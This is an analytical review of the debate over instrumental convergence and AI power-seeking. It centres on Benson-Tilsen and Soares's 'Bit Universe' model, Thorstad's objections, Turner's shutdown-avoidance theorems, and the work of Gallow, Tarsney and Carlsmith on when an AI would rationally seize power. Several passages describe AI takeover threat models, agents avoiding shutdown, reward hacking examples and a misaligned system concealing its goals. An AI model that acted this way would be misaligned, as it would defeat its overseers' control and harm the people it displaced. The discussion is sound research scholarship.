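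In the Bit Universe, the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what happens when *h*, the region where people live, has a low weight but, as Thorstad points out, they give no reason to expect a low weight. Designers would want *h* to have a high weight, and Thorstad thinks they could easily give it one. The agent would then look for chances to move resources into *h* from regions it valued less, which is "not obviously a bad thing".

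This is correct for the baseline strings, and the weight doesn't have to be very high. If each 1 in *h* has a weight of 0.75, leaving *h* at 1111 scores 3 in *h* and 2 in *g*, for a total of 5. Burning two bits of *h* lowers the total to 4.5, and burning all four lowers it to 4. The agent values a 1 in *g* more than a 1 in *h*, but it leaves *h* alone because *g* contains its own fuel and burning two bits of *h* adds only one more 1 to *g*. Adding more regions like *g*, with the same weight, makes no difference, since burning all four bits of *h* still adds only two points elsewhere.

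That example favours Thorstad in that *h* starts in the state the agent likes best. Suppose instead that *h* starts as 1010 and people want to keep it that way. The agent still counts 1s, and *g* is still 0000 with a weight of 1. The table gives the best outcome at three weights. In its last two rows, the agent instead gets points for each bit of *h* that matches 1010.

| What the agent values in *h* | Weight per bit | Final *h* | Final *g* | Score | Score if *h* is left alone |
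|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1s | 0.75 | 1X1X | 111X | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 1s | 3 | 1111 | 1XXX | 13 | 8 |
| Bits that match 1010 | 0.75 | 1010 | 11XX | 5 | 5 |
| Bits that match 1010 | 3 | 1010 | 11XX | 14 | 14 |

At a weight of 0.25, the agent strips *h*. At 0.75, the weight that protected 1111, it keeps the two 1s and burns the two 0s, which it values only as fuel. At 3, it burns three bits of *g* and uses two of the three units to turn *h* into 1111. This is the transfer into *h* that Thorstad predicts, and it destroys the pattern that people wanted.

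Leaving *h* at 1010 is never the agent's best plan, whatever weight it puts on the 1s, because it can gain a point by burning the two 0s in *h* and using the energy in *g*. Above a weight of 1 it rewrites *h* completely, and raising the weight further only makes rewriting more attractive. But if the agent values the right pattern, even a weight of 0.75, lower than its weight on *g*, is enough for it to leave *h* alone.

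These results partly support both sides. Thorstad is right that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight, and that a sufficiently high one would stop the agent from draining what it values in *h*. But a high weight would not stop the agent from rewriting the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had made this point generally, writing that an agent which cares about a region "optimizes that region to satisfy its values". The dispute therefore depends on whether designers can give an agent a goal that ranks the states of *h* roughly as people do, which the theorems do not address. They hold for both the agent that counts 1s and the agent that matches 1010, and do not show which a designer is likely to produce.

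In the 2026 paper, Thorstad discusses the content of a system's goals without using the model. Thorstad argues that almost any system will have slightly wrong goals, and that one that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. A forecast of catastrophe requires much worse misalignment, and Thorstad describes two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent assigns far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so strongly that achievable gains outweigh the disvalue of disempowerment.

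Both have counterparts in the model. The agent with a weight of 0.25 on *h* gives it too little weight, and the condition of Theorem 3 describes swamping, since the gain elsewhere exceeds everything at stake in *h*. The agent that rewrites 1010 is harder to classify. It cares about *h* more than about anything else, and a designer could not correct it by raising the weight, though one could say that it assigns too little disvalue to the loss of the pattern.

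The 2026 paper reviews several ways in which a system might acquire the wrong goals. One is reward mis-specification, in which designers reward something that only approximates what they want. In an example Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a goal that works well in training leads to bad results in new surroundings. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad grants that designers may not notice such errors, because complex systems are hard to interpret and a system with a bad goal could gain by concealing it.

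The Bit Universe contains a simple version of the same difficulty. If designers test a heavily weighted agent only where *h* is 1111 and people want it to stay that way, an agent that counts 1s and an agent that preserves what people want will behave identically. They will behave differently only when *h* is something like 1010.

Thorstad replies that these errors are unlikely to become catastrophically large. Designers might badly mis-specify a goal if they had to write it as a simple formula, but we can't assume that a superintelligent system would need such a formula, and Thorstad uses the exchange with GPT-4o to illustrate this. Thorstad also expects misgeneralization to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in more varied surroundings. He notes that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that their errors are far smaller than Catastrophic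 Goal Pursuit requires.

This is a reasonable argument against extrapolating from tomatoes and keys. It also weakens the analogy with the Bit Universe, where the designer has to write the goal as a formula and the agent never learns anything. But an agent may still understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it, and whether training reliably prevents this is an empirical question about real systems.

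### Thorstad's restatement and the original

Thorstad's restatement changes the model in three ways. Two alter the numbers, and the third leaves one theorem without content.

The first two assumptions are that utility is summed over time and that only 1s can burn. The second fits Thorstad's description of a 1 as an unspent bit and a 0 as a spent one.

The rule about fuel matters most when *g* starts as 0000, because *g* then provides no energy. Suppose *h* starts at 1111 with a weight of 0.75, and that, at first, only the final state counts. Under Thorstad's rule, an agent that leaves *h* alone can do nothing in *g* and scores 3, while an agent that strips *h* scores 4. The agent therefore strips *h*, which it would have left alone under the original rule. To protect *h*, its weight must now be above 1 instead of above 0.5.

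Summing utility over time makes the result depend on how many steps the agent has. Burning a bit in *h* lowers utility by 0.75 per step immediately and raises utility in *g* by 1 per step from the next step on, for a net gain of 0.25 per step from then on. The agent leaves *h* alone if it has fewer than four steps, starts to burn it if it has more than four, and burns all of it if it has eight or more. Over a long period, summing utility therefore gives the same result as counting only the final state. The two methods can still differ in the general model, because an agent that cares only about the final state could ruin a region and restore it before the end without losing any utility.

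The fuel rule also changes which bit the agent burns in an example from the original paper. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine three regions with one bit each: a 0 in the highest-weighted region, a 0 in the middle one, and a 1 in the lowest. Their agent burns the middle bit to flip the highest-weighted bit, and spares the 1 because it already has some value. Under Thorstad's rule the middle bit cannot burn, so the agent burns the 1 instead. Thorstad's summary, that agents always prefer to burn bits in lower-weighted regions to flip bits in higher-weighted ones, is true of the restated model but not of the original.

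The third change concerns Theorem 2. In the original, the agent takes resources from the region and adopts a new plan elsewhere that uses them. Thorstad's version compares two strategies that differ only inside the region. If the agent is indifferent to the region, the two must have equal utility, so the condition that one score higher than the other can never hold. In the baseline, one strategy would turn *g* into 11XX and leave *h* untouched, while the other would turn *g* into 11XX and also burn *h*, leaving four units of energy unspent. Both score 2. The original theorem's result depends on the agent being able to spend those four units.

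Thorstad's Theorem 3 has a milder form of the same flaw. Its condition can hold, because a difference inside the region can add up over several steps, but only if the agent's actions improve the region by the agent's own standards. Such an agent is tending the region, whereas Thorstad describes the theorem as being about "pillaging" it.

Little of this affects the objection. Thorstad explains informally that an agent will take a cheap lunch if doing so lets it gain more elsewhere. That explanation matches the original theorem, and the challenges respond to it, so they would be the same if Thorstad had copied the formal statements exactly. The first two changes don't make the model more favourable to Thorstad either, since a designer needs a higher weight to protect 1111 under the restated fuel rule.

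The argument about designers is the exception. If a 1 is an unspent bit, an agent that fills *h* with 1s is storing energy there, so Thorstad understandably doubts that this would be bad for the people in *h*. In the original model, though, a 1 is only the arrangement the agent happens to prefer, and people may have wanted the 0s.

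## Replies and later work on the points in dispute

Benson-Tilsen, Soares and MIRI do not appear to have replied publicly to Thorstad's objection. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, written in 2021, three years before Thorstad's paper, discusses the wider argument but does not answer the objection. In it, Soares agrees with Carlsmith that the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low".

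The model came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments under Thorstad's blog update of December 2024. One commenter granted that the arguments about power-seeking are not fully true, "especially not the early papers", but thought that rejecting power-seeking because of MIRI's work went too far. The commenter saw plenty of evidence for power-seeking in real systems and pointed to later work by Dan Hendrycks, who argues from evolution. The commenter also suggested redefining power-seeking as the minimization of free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between what a living system predicts and what it senses.

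Thorstad agreed that it would be unfair to conclude much from the failure of MIRI's argument. The working paper discussed the model because it had influenced some effective altruists, and because Thorstad knew of no other formal work that differed substantially from the approach of Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad rated Turner's results far higher, calling them mathematically sophisticated and academically rigorous, and said the MIRI paper was neither. Thorstad said that evolutionary arguments would need a separate paper, and that he mostly addresses arguments that have appeared in leading journals and conferences. He also argued that if nearly every system minimizes free energy, showing that AI systems do so brings us no closer to showing that they will disempower anyone. The commenter accepted this point. The commenter's main point also holds, because AI systems might seek power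 even if no theorem shows that they will.

The journal editor who rejected Thorstad's paper had an even lower opinion of the arguments it criticized than Thorstad did. In a passage Thorstad quotes, the editor says they range from "silly napkin-math" to speculative metaphysics to formal work on reinforcement learning, and describes most of them as the work of computer scientists "verging into bad philosophy of mind and futurism". According to Thorstad, leading journals most often reject such papers because referees and editors think the positions they criticize are too poor to deserve comment. But the editor doesn't identify a false premise or a gap in a proof in the quoted passage, so it is mainly evidence of the arguments' reputation among philosophers.

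Carlsmith conceded more, although his response to Thorstad concerned his own 2021 report, not the model. In a later comment that refers back to this response, he calls the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the report. The report had argued that a system which misbehaves on some inputs will probably seek power on some inputs. Carlsmith still finds this reasonable, but says that showing a system will seek power on the inputs it actually receives requires working out how hard it is to control its objectives, capabilities and circumstances. For example, most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort isn't worth it to them, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

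Carlsmith in effect accepts that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization. For AI systems that could not take over easily, he sees no very clean argument for expecting them to try, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. He thinks that something close to the classic argument still applies to systems that could take over very easily. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is such a system, since nobody can resist or surprise it.

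### Turner's theorem about options

As a second-year doctoral student in computer science, Turner published a walkthrough of the model's proofs. Turner described it as a reasonable toy model and reported becoming slightly more concerned about existential risk from AI because of it.

Turner later looked for a result with weaker assumptions. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner writes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion relies on the AI's utility function depending on resources, and calls this "a big assumption" because one can ask what resources are and why the AI's utility must depend on them. In their model, however, resources matter only as a means of reaching a better final state.

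Turner and colleagues left resources out of their model and used Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent moves between a finite number of states that each carry a reward. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the first part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the second. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

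In an example from the post, the agent can either eat candy and stay in that state for good, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. If these three endings have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, then waiting is best in four of the six possible orders, because those put the 3 on the chocolate or the hug. Shutdown resembles eating the candy because it leaves the agent with no further choices. Turner and colleagues infer that agents will tend to avoid being switched off, and conjecture that they will also gather resources at the expense of others.

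Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The count would be evidence about behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with any of the shuffled versions. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers would make robbery attractive. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most shuffles favour a crime. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make a decent person much more likely to commit one, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system with some capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable though imperfect data, would not acquire its values that way either.

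The count also depends on how one divides up the states. If the candy comes in four flavours, each a separate ending, four of the six endings come from eating the candy at once, which is now best under two-thirds of the assignments. Thorstad similarly replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, then by the theorem, going there is best under most assignments. One could reply that an intelligent agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states on which the conclusion about shutdown depends.

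Turner has since criticized the post on different grounds. In a note added to it in 2023, Turner stands by its narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In follow-up work, Turner no longer assumes that agents act optimally.

### Agents with randomly chosen goals

In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow grants Bostrom an assumption that Thorstad disputes, but still finds little support for Bostrom's conclusion. Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could be has a number for how well it would satisfy the agent, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected satisfaction. Gallow then asks whether we could predict anything about the agent's choices without knowing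 its desires.

Gallow finds that the agent is more likely than chance to prefer acts that leave less to luck, acts that preserve its current desires, and acts that give it more choices later. Preserving desires is on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but Gallow finds no general bias towards the others, which are survival, self-improvement, technology and resources. Keeping choices open may sometimes require resources, but it is a different aim from acquiring them.

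Part of the reason is that acquiring things has drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and might not work. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology or your atoms, because getting them would delay the milk. Like the Bit Universe agent that needs only two 1s, this agent falls outside Theorem 2.

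A critic objected that Gallow's decision problems contain nothing like the actions on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that the critic should instead dispute the probability distribution over desires, and asked which distribution would be better. Anyone who claims that "most" agents would seek resources, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares, must also answer that question.

Tarsney gets a more positive result by defining power and testing whether agents with random utility functions choose it. Tarsney thinks Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems give only limited support to instrumental convergence, because they assume so much about the agent's situation, including separate regions and particular rules for producing resources. In Tarsney's framework, the agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. Its power at any point is the range of probabilities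 it could give to the outcomes from there. Its utility function is random, and shuffling the utilities among the outcomes always gives an equally likely function.

Tarsney proves that if one position allows everything that another allows and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the first position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. For example, with three possible outcomes, an agent in a weak position can raise the probability of any one to 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise any one to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent expects 0.625 in the weak position and 0.85 in the strong one. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers the strong position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Money, energy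 and computing power might strengthen an agent in this way, though Tarsney says that supposing they help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealization.

Real choices rarely have this form, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney extends the results to some positions that lead to different outcomes, but proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can work. For any such ranking, some ways of generating a random agent's utility function make the agent more likely to choose a lower-ranked position over a higher-ranked one.

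The proof compares two positions. With ten outcomes, for example, the first position lets the agent veto one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it boost one outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the veto and about 0.92 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 gets about 0.11 from the veto and 0.25 from the boost. So we have to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

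In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, having more resources always satisfies Tarsney's first condition, because the agent can leave the extra unused. Taking resources from the human region *h* doesn't satisfy it in the baseline case, because an agent that burns *h* can no longer end with *h* intact, and an agent that leaves *h* alone cannot fill *g* with 1s. Neither choice allows everything the other does, so the result about greater power doesn't favour either one. An agent that is indifferent to *h* will burn it, but we can predict this only because we know what the agent cares about.

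Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about agents with no prospect of near-absolute power. In a world of many strong agents, pursuing power is risky and can rule out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Power in this sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If everyone ordering a pizza would defer to anyone else's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney also does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

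### When seeking power would be rational

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work, and sets out three groups of conditions for the kind of power-seeking that could lead to a loss of human control.

- *Agency:* The system makes plans, acts on them consistently, and considers plans for gaining power that its designers did not intend.
- *Motivation:* It cares about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen computing power.
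- *Incentives:* Given everything it cares about, its best plan for seizing power is better than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet roughly the first two conditions, since a good AI employee would meet them, and thinks that existing agents already meet many of the agency conditions. The argument for expecting the right incentives is much less clear, even for superintelligent agents. Whether a system has those incentives depends on how satisfied it is without seizing power, how likely it is to succeed, how much it values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how much it dislikes failure.

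Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose her present life is worth 60 to her, the money is worth 100, the lying and stealing reduce the value of a successful theft by 20, and getting caught is worth 0. Theft then has an expected value of 40, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 95%, theft is worth 76 and she steals. But if the lying and stealing reduce the value by 50, theft is worth only 47.5 even with a 95% chance of success, and she stays honest.

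Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent knows the result of every action, so it never has to weigh the risk of failure. Carlsmith suggests that the classic argument works best for a system with a similar advantage, one that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system hardly needs to consider failure. If it objects to one method, it can probably find another, just as an employee who would never lie might still use a legal loophole to get the same money. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough for it to try.

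That argument makes it harder to rely on rules against particular methods, such as some of the side-constraints that Thorstad suggests. It does not show that a system strongly averse to disempowering people by any method would take over, since that aversion would count against every route to takeover. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose very quickly, but does not think this is obvious. By then, slightly weaker AI systems may have improved computer security and be helping to monitor the new one.

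### Evidence from real systems

Random goals only represent our ignorance of what an agent wants. Real systems acquire their goals through training, and Thorstad's 2026 paper adds two cases to those of the tomatoes and the keys. In one, a system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick when the system let go. It learned to turn the red brick upright and let it fall. In the other, an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop as fast as possible, and then caused deforestation in new environments.

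The tree-chopping agent looks like an agent stripping a region of its resources, but it was applying what it had learned in training in places where that no longer made sense. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent strips a region because it has worked out that this best serves its goal. Both cases show that designers can fail to get the behaviour they want, but neither involves a system that could understand an explanation of the mistake.

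Thorstad put hypothetical cases to GPT-4o because it could understand them. One involved giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. In another, Thorstad asked whether it would collect keys in a game but leave the chests unopened, as an agent in an earlier experiment had done. GPT-4o called this "inefficient and suboptimal" because the game gave points for opened chests and not for keys. It had correctly identified what the designers wanted, but in both exchanges it was only answering a question and gave up nothing by refusing. A better test would give a capable system a real task, make a forbidden shortcut the easiest way to complete it, and record what the system did.

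The theorems in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model hold for any agent that meets their conditions, so the training failures and the conversations with GPT-4o do not test the model. They are relevant only to whether real systems are likely to have goals that meet those conditions.
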